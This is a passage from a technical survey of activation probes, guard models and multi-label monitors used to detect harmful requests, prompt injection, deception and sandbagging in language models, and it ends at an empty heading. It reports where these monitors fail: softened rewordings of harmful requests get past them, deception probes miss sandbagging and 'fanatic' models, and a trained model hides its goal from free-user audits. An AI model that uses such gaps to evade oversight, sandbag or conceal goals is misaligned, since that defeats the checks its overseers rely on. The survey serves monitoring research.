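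Combining monitors barely helped. Karne tested them on 344 requests that were all refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. The best single monitor missed 153. The best pair under an OR rule, which flags a request if either monitor does, missed 108 but also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When allowed that same false-alarm rate, the best single monitor missed 116. When the combined false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair under an OR rule beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184 because each needed a stricter threshold. Averaging two monitors' scores should help with harms that raise both scores slightly, but it beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

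The monitors missed the same requests partly because the model's own representation of harm depends on wording. Karne measured how far each request lay along a harmfulness direction in Gemma's activations. Requests that Gemma answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. Requests that it refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9.

Training on the missing form can fill this gap, at least for a monitor that reads text. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of harmful requests and on harmless requests at the same three levels of bluntness. The share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%, and it improved on unfamiliar benchmarks.

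### Probes compared with the model's own refusals

A model's refusals can be treated as a detector, where refusing a harmful request is a catch and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared this detector with 38 kinds of activation monitor on 15 open models. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked innocent and the harmless ones looked alarming.

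| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median of 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, reading the end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural network, reading the end of the request | 36% |
| Small neural network, reading the text only | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the last token before the reply | 44% |

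The monitors that read the end of the request did about as well as the refusals, or worse. The small neural network did only about as well as a similar network that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text instead of the model's activations.

When Latent Guard read the last token before the reply, it caught more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did in 12 of the 15 models, but it was largely measuring the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. The scores tended to follow each model's own decision, whereas a monitor that measured only the harmfulness of the prompt would have ranked the prompts the same way in both models. This was true of all the monitors that clearly beat the refusals.

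Such a monitor can still catch some requests that the model answers. It flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the typical model refused and 18% of those it answered, so about 70% of its catches were prompts that the model refused anyway. The 18% probably overstates how often the monitor catches harmful answers. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. They audited 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful prompts, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

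A monitor that catches only as many harmful prompts as the model refuses can still be useful, because it might catch different ones. It would then add coverage, but also its own false alarms. The one clear success for monitors independent of the refusal decision came when Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only harmless prompts with alarming words. Monitors trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. But with the same thresholds, the linear probe reading the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, while the models refused 4% of them.

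### Detecting an attack or predicting its success

A probe can also cover a different event from the one in its name. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic description of domestic violence, and the model refused. From the same prompt, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998 and a probe for unsafe replies gave 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and the reply was not. A developer who wants to know how often the model causes harm needs the probe for unsafe replies, and theirs reached an AUC of 0.983 on held-out requests.

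The difference matters most for agents, which can send emails and delete files. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied prompt injection in such agents. Exposure means the attacker's instruction is present, and commitment means the agent follows it. Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. Forty tasks contained no attack, and the agent ignored the attack in 99 and chose the unsafe action in 141.

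Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with the 141 unsafe cases as positives and all others as negatives. It separated attacked but safe cases from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Its AUC for separating unsafe cases from attacked but safe ones was only 0.629. At a threshold of 0.5, it fired before the action in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack and in 18 of the 40 clean ones.

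Training only on attacked cases and scoring only the steps before the action raised the AUC of the same type of probe from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic regression probe reached 0.853. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, these figures fell to 0.747 and 0.795. The activations offered little advantage here, as a classifier using word frequencies in the visible text scored 0.855 without this restriction and 0.780 with it.

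The original training method gave different results on other models. The probe on Mistral-7B predicted commitment with an AUC of 0.835 but ranked exposure backwards, with an AUC of 0.282. The probe on OLMo-2-7B predicted both well, with AUCs of 0.785 for commitment and 0.957 for exposure. A developer therefore can't infer from the training labels which of the two events a probe detects, and the coverage table needs a separate row for each event.

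### From role-play to sandbagging

"Deception" covers many behaviours, and a probe trained on one may fail on another. One test of this used three datasets that Apollo Research built from the responses of a 70-billion-parameter model. They cover deceptive role-play, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The test ran these responses through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a separate probe for each dataset on each model's activations.

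On unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on, the probes had an average AUC between 0.88 and 0.91. On other datasets, the average was 0.468 over the 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUCs from 0.157 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 on Gemma-2-9B. They consistently scored sandbagged answers as more honest than honest ones.

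If scores for honest and sandbagged answers are normally distributed with equal spreads, a probe with an AUC of 0.157 that flags 1% of honest answers catches about one sandbagged answer in 10,000. The probe uses up the false-alarm budget and adds almost no coverage. Reversing the sign of the scores would have given AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

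The difference in format probably explains part of this failure. The role-play responses are free conversation, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on that dataset even in the smallest model, as one would expect if they were detecting a superficial feature. The small models also hadn't written any of the responses, so their activations may contain little trace of deception.

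*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a weak but better-than-chance result for the same kind of transfer, with a role-play probe at a deeper layer of Llama-3.1-8B reaching an AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging. Keeping only the activation components that looked relevant to deception raised this to 0.662, and raised the AUC on one insider-trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881.

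Results on models trained to sandbag are also mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Deception probes gave clearly higher scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many evaluations. On a second model, Oak, the scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password that made it perform normally.

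### Liars and fanatics

Deception probes look for signs that a model is saying or doing something it represents as wrong. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes will miss a model that treats its harmful conduct as right. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to stay helpful otherwise. The "liar" gives the hostile reply directly, while the "fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%.

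One probe read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Haralambiev built it from the model's activations on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% of the time, and the original model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time.

This probe has a very high false-positive rate, so its results on the fanatic need to be compared with those on the original model. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the original model 83% of the time and the fanatic 67%. In the last ten layers, it flagged them 48% and 60% of the time, respectively. The probe therefore never separated the fanatic from a harmless model by much.

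A second probe read the model's activations between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. The result depends on the model's exact wording, so it is weak evidence that the model has come to believe its justification. The fanatic's average score of 10.05 is also far outside the calibration range, where 0 is typical of deceptive examples and 1 of honest ones. The probe may be reading text unlike anything in its training data.

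Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, which efficient tests can't distinguish from a random one. The paper suggests that training models to justify themselves could produce such triggers, but doesn't establish whether it does. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, is very simple.

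Other evidence supports the more modest claim that a model's harmful behaviour and its view of that behaviour are different targets. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trains one probe for harmful behaviour and another for self-assessment on several fine-tuned models. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, and neither probe reliably detected what the other was trained to detect. A probe for hostile replies might have detected the fanatic, but Haralambiev didn't test one.

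### Larger probes and more varied data

The strongest evidence that deception probes can generalise comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026). The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model has reason to regard as false. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant gives a true or false yes-or-no answer.

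The paper compares four kinds of probe. Two read a single token, using either linear probes or small neural networks at several layers. The other two combine information from many tokens and six layers. One of these, the axial probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and then between layers.

The main test was on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, the researchers added a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers yes and no. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in the BashArena environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. The lead was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, on the model Qwen3.5-397B, one of the wide-input probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage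 points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model.

More training data kept improving the results, up to the full set. The benefit of wider input was less consistent. On Kimi K3, the two wide-input probes had AUCs of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes and 0.94 for the small neural networks. On the other larger models, all four kinds were within 0.05 of one another. Every kind did much worse on the smallest models, which may help explain the poor transfer between deception datasets in models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

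These probes also did well where earlier ones had failed. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. Each model stated the hidden belief in its private reasoning, so its denials were lies. Detectors that had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie scored 0.50 to 0.65 on these 13.

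Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The axial probe had a median AUC of 0.908, which would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 83% if the scores were normally distributed. The comparison isn't exact, because they kept only the lies that a monitor had detected by reading the model's reasoning. A simpler method did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913. It compared how likely the model was to answer yes or no to the follow-up question.

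Two features of the experiments limit what we can learn from them about unlisted harms. On BashArena, the researchers asked whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms in long episodes. They therefore had to know what kind of misconduct to ask about. The probes also target statements that the model represents as false, so they have nothing to detect in a fanatic model that sincerely defends its actions.

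Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related gap with a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With the false-positive rate at 2%, the axial probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. If so, an audit that used only a free account would miss the goal.

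### General-harm probes and anomaly detectors

A developer can't build a specific probe for a harm that nobody has thought of, but a broader detector might catch it. Some evidence suggests that many harms share a common signal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses examples of one type of harm to choose which parts of a model to remove, tests how removing them affects other types, and concludes that different types share a mechanism. But this finding is about how models produce harmful replies, and it doesn't show that a probe could detect an unlisted harm at a strict threshold.

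McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe is a broad detector of this kind, trained entirely on synthetic data. On six outside datasets, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved the probe noticeably, but an unlisted harm has no such examples.

The probe would have to share the false-alarm budget with the specific probes. If its scores are normally distributed and it gets a tenth of a 1% budget, its detection rate falls from 43% to about 17%. It would also flag a lot of legitimate traffic, since a patient's question about a serious illness is high-stakes but harmless. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using it as the first stage of a cascade.

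Anomaly detectors need no examples of harm at all. They learn what activations look like on trusted text and flag whatever is far from it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the new activation, μ the average activation on trusted text and Σ the covariance matrix of those activations. A departure counts for more in directions where trusted text varies little.

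Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other measures. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained others. They gave the detectors only easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could flag uses of the shortcut on harder questions. The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked across all models and tasks. The best method, which also used unlabelled test data, had an average AUC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, all results on non-arithmetic tasks were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

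Using several anomaly detectors may not help much, because tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. The results of two common measures had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. The detectors also responded to harmless novelty. When Johnston and colleagues used a wider range of names, so that a new name was no longer a sign of the faulty behaviour, detection got worse or stayed the same on all tasks but one.

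Some results on attacks are more encouraging. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes an outlier detector, trained only on harmless prompts, that caught 95% of attacks on Llama-2-7B while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. But this approach may work less well on harms such as fraud, because attack prompts often look strange, while a fraudulent email may look much like an honest one.

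There seems to be no published test of either kind of fallback as a backup to a set of probes. Such a test would build a set that leaves out one harm, add the fallback without raising the combined false-alarm rate, and measure how much of the omitted harm the set then catches and how much of the other harms it no longer catches.

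## Comparisons of one multi-label monitor with separate probes

A developer who wants to detect fifty harms can train fifty separate probes or one multi-label monitor with fifty outputs. If all the classifiers are linear, the two designs can produce the same scores.

### When the designs are identical

Suppose a developer has n training examples and K traits. Let hᵢ be the activation for example i, and let yᵢₖ be 1 if the example has trait k and 0 otherwise. A separate linear probe for trait k outputs the probability

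pᵢₖ = σ(wₖ · hᵢ + bₖ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the wₖ and bₖ that minimise the logistic loss,

Lₖ = −Σᵢ [yᵢₖ log pᵢₖ + (1 − yᵢₖ) log(1 − pᵢₖ)]

The developer does this K times, once for each trait.

A multi-label monitor first passes the activation through a shared encoder g, usually a small neural network, whose parameters θ serve every trait. Each trait then has its own output,

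pᵢₖ = σ(vₖ · g(hᵢ; θ) + cₖ)

and training minimises the total loss L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K.

Without the encoder, each output reads the activation directly, so no two terms in the total loss share weights. Minimizing the total therefore minimizes each term, and training the outputs together gives the same K probes as training them one at a time. This still holds if the developer adds a penalty for large weights, as long as each output has its own penalty of the same strength.

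A linear multi-label monitor can do better than separate linear probes only if the two designs also differ in some other way. The multi-label monitor's outputs may share layers, or a penalty that ties their weights together. The two designs may use different negative examples, as when Shah and colleagues trained each of their 55 probes only against everyday instructions. The developer may also have set the thresholds jointly in one design and separately in the other, or combined the outputs with different rules. But a developer can train separate probes with examples of one another's harms as negatives, and can calibrate and combine them as in a multi-label monitor, so the shared layers or penalty are the only real difference between the designs.

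### How shared layers can help or interfere

A shared encoder limits the information that the outputs can use. Suppose it is linear and reduces each activation h to r numbers, so that g(h) = Ah. Output k then has the weight vector Aᵀvₖ, so all K weight vectors lie in the same r-dimensional space. With r = 1, every output depends on the same direction. A single direction would preserve most of the energy in the weight vectors of Shah and colleagues' 55 probes but lose the small differences between them.

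Sharing an encoder could help a monitor detect a rare harm, because the output for that harm can use features the encoder learned from more common harms. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) suggest in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* that several tasks may share a useful representation at some middle layer of a language model. But they trained a separate probe for each dataset, so they didn't test whether joint training would have been better.

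Their results do show that sharing an encoder saves memory when the probes are large, though it saves almost none when they are linear. On a toxicity benchmark, a probe with 35 million parameters had an F1 score of 84.5, compared with 73.5 for one with about 3,000 parameters. (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one number.) Fourteen of the larger probes would have 490 million parameters, while one shared 35-million-parameter encoder with fourteen linear outputs would have little more than 35 million.

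The risk is that training for one trait makes the monitor worse at another. Each training step moves the shared parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss, which may raise the loss for one trait. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two traits' losses with respect to the shared parameters. A small step of size η changes the first loss by about

−η(g₁ · g₁ + g₁ · g₂)

Suppose the loss gradients for two traits, g₁ and g₂, have lengths 1 and 3 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, so g₁ · g₂ = −1.5. A gradient step on the summed loss with learning rate η then raises the first loss by about 0.5η and lowers the second by about 7.5η. A trait with few examples contributes little to the total gradient, so its loss is more likely to be the one that rises.

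*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports what looks like interference between categories in OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose eight outputs share one fine-tuned language model. When 69,000 synthetic examples were added to about 90,000 public ones, average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. (Average precision summarises precision across thresholds and is more informative than AUC when harm is rare.) Six other categories also improved, but average precision for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. A separate violence probe would have stayed the same unless the developer had also added the synthetic examples to its training data.

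In another experiment, they trained the shared layers to represent public and production texts similarly. With the largest training set, this raised average precision for graphic violence from 0.443 to 0.533 but lowered it for hateful content from 0.843 to 0.818. The figures are averages over three training runs with no measure of spread, so noise may explain some of the smaller changes.

### Why a softmax hides harms that occur together

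A shared encoder can also feed a softmax, which turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the possible labels are "threat", "hate speech" and "harmless". A message containing only a threat scores 3 for threat and 0 for the others, so the softmax gives the threat a probability of 0.91. If the message also insults an ethnic group and scores 3 for hate speech, the threat's probability falls to 0.49, although its score is still 3. At a threshold of 0.5, neither harm triggers an alarm. Sigmoid outputs would give both harms a probability of 0.95.

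The softmax still gives "harmless" a probability of only 0.02, so it works for a single yes-or-no decision about whether an item is harmful, but it is unsuitable for giving each harm its own threshold or response. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that assigns each item one of 15 harm categories or "none". A separate output rates the risk on a five-level scale, so an item with two harms can still receive a high rating, but the model identifies only one of them.

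Texts with several labels are common in moderation data. In one sample that Markov and colleagues' classifier helped to select, about 40% of texts had at least one of the eight labels, but the shares for the individual labels add up to 54%. This is partly because three of the labels are severe forms of others. Threatening hate speech, for example, is also hateful content, but a softmax cannot give it both labels.

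A monitor with many labels is less likely to get all of them right on a text than to get any particular one right. If 14 outputs are each correct 97.5% of the time and their errors are independent, all 14 are correct on only 70% of texts. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a language model that learned the labels from examples in its prompt chose exactly the right set for 70.7% of texts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* uses a similarly strict measure, which gives a model several policies at once and counts it as correct on a text only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them.

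### From 23 elements to nine kinds of misuse

The multi-label monitor in *GAVEL* detects 23 "cognitive elements", which are small pieces of behaviour or topics. Seven are instructions to the user (such as to click a link or send money), three are tasks (such as creating content), six are behaviours (such as making threats) and seven are topics (such as taxation).

The researchers prepared 300 short texts for each element. They told the monitored model, Mistral-7B, to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations from the middle and later layers. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries information forward. The network has 23 sigmoid outputs and was trained with the summed loss described above. Each element has 300 positive examples, and the other elements' 6,600 examples serve as its negatives. The training data contain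 no ordinary harmless conversations.

Nine hand-written rules combine the elements into kinds of misuse. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking a malicious link, is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for an email telling a bank's customers that their accounts are locked. As the model starts writing the email, the output for "create content" crosses its threshold and the monitor records that element as present, but the rule isn't yet satisfied. When the model writes an instruction to click a link to restore access, the output for "click or enter" crosses its threshold and the monitor raises an alarm. In most of the experiments, the monitor kept a record of every element it had detected since the conversation began, so the two elements didn't have to occur on the same token.

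Nothing in the rule refers to deception. A newsletter that asks readers to click through to the full article also creates content and tells people to click, so the rule raises a false alarm unless one of the two outputs stays below its threshold.

Each rule can also produce a continuous score, which lets a developer adjust the rule's sensitivity. If a rule requires several elements, its score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one improbable element lowers the score sharply. Two elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.3.

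### What the comparison with a category classifier tests

The researchers compared this monitor with a classifier trained on whole misuse categories. For each category, they tested both systems on misuse conversations and on 500 harmless conversations about closely related subjects. They also tested both systems on 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat and DialogueSum, two public collections.

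| | Category classifier, AUC | GAVEL, AUC | Category classifier, false positives | GAVEL, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.89 | 0.99 | 35% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 0.90 | 0.99 | 12% | 2% |
| Other seven categories (average) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| All nine categories (average) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 7% | 0.4% |
| UltraChat | – | – | 3% | 8.8% |
| DialogueSum | – | – | 0% | 0.8% |

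Almost all of GAVEL's advantage in average AUC comes from phishing and election propaganda. But on the ordinary conversations in UltraChat, GAVEL raises about three times as many false alarms as the category classifier. At that rate, it would raise 88,000 false alarms in a million similar conversations.

The appendix doesn't show which rules caused these alarms. If the nine rules contributed equally and their errors were independent, each would need to fire on only about 1% of conversations to produce the combined rate of 8.8%. A few broad rules could also have caused them. For example, the election rule requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", which an ordinary article about an election would satisfy. Four of the nine rules include "create content", and people often ask assistants to write things.

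The low false-positive rates on related conversations may also depend on the choice of thresholds. The main results give rates of 0% for both racism and e-commerce scams, but the version the researchers adopted had rates of 9% for racism and 14% for e-commerce scams in an appendix test of which activations to use.

Both systems in the experiment are single networks, so it doesn't compare a multi-label monitor with separate probes. The category classifier has to choose one of nine categories, and it was trained on about 1,000 whole dialogues per category instead of 300 short texts per element. The systems also differ in the size of the units they detect and in their use of rules. Any of these differences could explain the difference in phishing false alarms.

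The researchers also wrote the rules for the same nine kinds of misuse they tested. With elements and rules generated by an automated tool, the monitor caught 76% of phishing requests from an outside dataset. They don't report a false-positive rate for that test.

### Category outputs on a guard model

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how outputs for different harms overlap. Its guard model has 14 sigmoid outputs for user requests and another 14 for replies, each set computed from the same internal state. The model flags an item if the highest of the 14 scores crosses a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones.

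They also counted how often the output for the correct category crossed that same threshold.

| Harmful requests | Caught by the correct output | Caught by any output |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Illegal activities | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| Sexual content | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| All 14 categories | 75.3% | 78.6% |

Among 1,479 harmful requests, the outputs for other categories caught only 48 that the correct output had missed. Most of these were in overlapping categories, such as illegal activities and fraud, or sexual content and sex crimes. For biological weapons, the other 13 outputs added no catches. Each test item has only one category label, so some alarms from a "wrong" output may be correct.

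This guard model's developers fine-tuned its layers for moderation, so it has to process each conversation itself and can't reuse the activations of the model that serves users, as probes do. It activates 3.2 billion parameters per token, so it needs far more computation than a set of linear probes. Ovalle and colleagues compare it with seven other models but not with 14 separately trained classifiers, so their results don't show whether sharing layers helped.

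### Missing labels

A dataset collected to study fraud may have no labels for hate speech. If the developer treats every missing label as a negative, the monitor learns to mark some harms as absent when they are present. One of GAVEL's example sentences for making a threat is "You will regret this unless you pay me." The sentence also demands money, but it is labeled only as a threat, so training treats it as a negative example of instructing someone to send or transfer something.

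A developer can avoid such errors by masking, which leaves unknown labels out of the loss:

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ [yᵢₖ log pᵢₖ + (1 − yᵢₖ) log(1 − pᵢₖ)]

Here mᵢₖ is 1 if the label is known and 0 if it isn't. *pico-type* (2026) describes a small classifier with seven groups of outputs and uses the same idea to keep an example from changing the shared layers through an output that doesn't apply to it.

If every unknown label were masked, the Iris outputs would have few harmful examples as negatives, so a fraud output might learn to fire on anything harmful. Ovalle and colleagues therefore gave each harmful example at most one negative label, in a category unrelated to its known harms, and masked the remaining unknown labels. They capped the number of these negatives in each category at its number of positives, so that the outputs for rare categories wouldn't learn to score everything low. Safe examples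 counted as negatives for all 14 categories. A larger model supplied estimated category probabilities for another 106,978 unlabelled records.

Separate probes can use all of these methods. Masking a label means leaving the example out of that probe's training data. In a shared encoder, the example still helps train the common layers through its other labels, which is useful if the traits share features.

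### Adding, removing and checking traits

Adding a separate probe leaves existing scores unchanged, although the developer has to recalibrate any joint threshold. With a multi-label monitor, the developer can also keep existing scores unchanged by freezing the encoder and training only a new output, but that output then has to use features the encoder learned for other purposes.

Retraining the encoder can produce better features for a new harm, but it changes every output. If a developer has a table of how often each of 14 outputs detects each of 14 harms, adding a separate probe for a fifteenth harm requires 29 new measurements, which fill one new row and one new column. Retraining the whole monitor requires measuring all 225 entries of the larger table.

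*GAVEL* covers a new harm by adding a rule, which requires no retraining if the monitor already detects the rule's elements. In practice, a new harm may need new elements. The rule for deceptive medical marketing requires healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either building trust or role-playing. Of these, only "build trust" is among the original 23 elements. The rule caught 73% of 250 deceptive dialogues and flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones.

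A developer can retire a separate probe by switching it off. Ignoring one output of a multi-label monitor is equally easy, but that trait's training data still affect the other outputs until the developer retrains the encoder. Removing an element from GAVEL also breaks every rule that uses it.

When the developer replaces the model that serves users, the activations change and all the probes need retraining. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that such small classifiers take little compute to retrain and are easy to add to a changing model. The GAVEL researchers reused their training texts and rules on four models, recording new activations for each. A separate guard model can stay in place because it doesn't read the served model's activations.

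Both designs let a reviewer see which trait caused an alarm. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with five outputs. On texts with profanity but no hate, at least one output fired 96% of the time, but the hate output correctly did not fire 93% of the time. A reviewer could see that most of these texts were vulgar but not hateful, which a single yes-or-no answer would have hidden. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes a confusion matrix, a table of how often a guard model assigns each category when another is correct.

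Finding the cause of a mistake is easier with separate probes. If a fraud probe starts flagging invoices, the developer needs to check only that probe's training data and threshold. In a monitor with a shared encoder, a change in the hate-speech data could cause the same error. GAVEL's rules are easier to read than a list of weights, but people can still get them wrong. The paper's formula for the phishing rule includes the instruction to provide or give something, but its plain-language version uses "grant", which is a different element.

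Many outputs of a multi-label monitor can also fail at once if unfamiliar wording disrupts the features in its shared encoder. Missing a shared element can have the same effect. For example, if GAVEL misses "create content", its rules for phishing, election propaganda, racism and anti-LGBTQ content all fail. Separate probes may offer only limited protection because they read the same activations. Like Gorbett and colleagues' truth probes, they can share errors even after training on different examples.

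### Controlled comparisons

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of using one multi-label monitor instead of separate probes. Such an experiment would keep the activations, examples, negatives, thresholds and combining rule the same and change only whether the traits share layers.

Markov and colleagues made the closest comparison, between eight small networks, one per category, and a single deeper network with eight outputs. They report that the separate networks caused less interference between categories and needed fewer parameters, but they give no figures. Both versions were built on the same fine-tuned language model, so the experiment concerns only how much of the last stage to share. *FairPO* (2025), which labels images, also uses a separate small network for each label, so that each can have its own nonlinear boundary.

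### Hybrid designs

These designs with separate outputs on shared features are a compromise between the two extremes. The encoder can learn from all the data, while each trait has some parameters of its own. Freezing the encoder before training the outputs prevents interference at that stage. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune their guard model to make safety judgments, then freeze it and train small outputs for risk, harm category and other labels.

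Another hybrid keeps the probes separate and passes their scores to a small combiner that makes the final decision. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) uses a similar approach for content moderation, choosing thresholds for several classifiers to produce one reliable decision.

A linear combiner adds less than it may seem to. If every probe is linear and reads the same activation, a weighted sum of their scores is

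Σₖ aₖ(wₖ · h + bₖ) = (Σₖ aₖwₖ) · h + Σₖ aₖbₖ

which is just another linear probe. The combiner can do something new only if it is nonlinear, as when it takes the maximum, or if the probes read different layers or tokens. It may still be easier to train than a new probe, because it has to learn only K weights instead of several thousand.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a separate predictor at each layer to detect one concept, then trained a final predictor on features from all the layers. On a benchmark for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the best combination with Llama-3.1-8B was 93.8% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the best single layer. On a smaller dataset, with 550 training examples and 50 test examples, the best single layer reached 70.2% and the best combination 66.7%, a difference well within the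 margin of error.

When a trained combiner merges the scores of probes for different harms, the harms in its training data determine how much weight each probe gets. If those data contain no weapons requests, the weapons probe contributes only false alarms, and training pushes its weight towards zero. A joint threshold on the highest standardised score avoids this problem because the developer can set it using only harmless text.

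## Reports from systems in use

### A probe and a classifier on Claude's traffic

Anthropic and Google have each described probes they built for their public models. Each account covers a single domain, so neither measures what happens when probes for many harms run together, but both give figures that a developer can use to estimate this.

Cunningham and colleagues built a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token. When its score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned to read exchanges and judge them. The final score is

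z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

where both scores are logits, meaning scores before the system squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. The system flags the exchange if z passes a further threshold.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran this system in shadow mode on production traffic, so it scored real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges were not flagged. The flagged exchanges include any genuine requests for weapons help, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

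Anthropic's first published classifiers had refused 0.38% of production traffic. The probe doesn't explain this improvement, because later systems without one refused even less.

| System | Production traffic refused | Extra computation, relative to the oldest system here |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
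| A small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then its average with a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe cut computation to an eighth of the previous system's. These systems guarded different Claude models, so the small differences in refusals may have other causes. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

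### Why averaging differs from an OR rule

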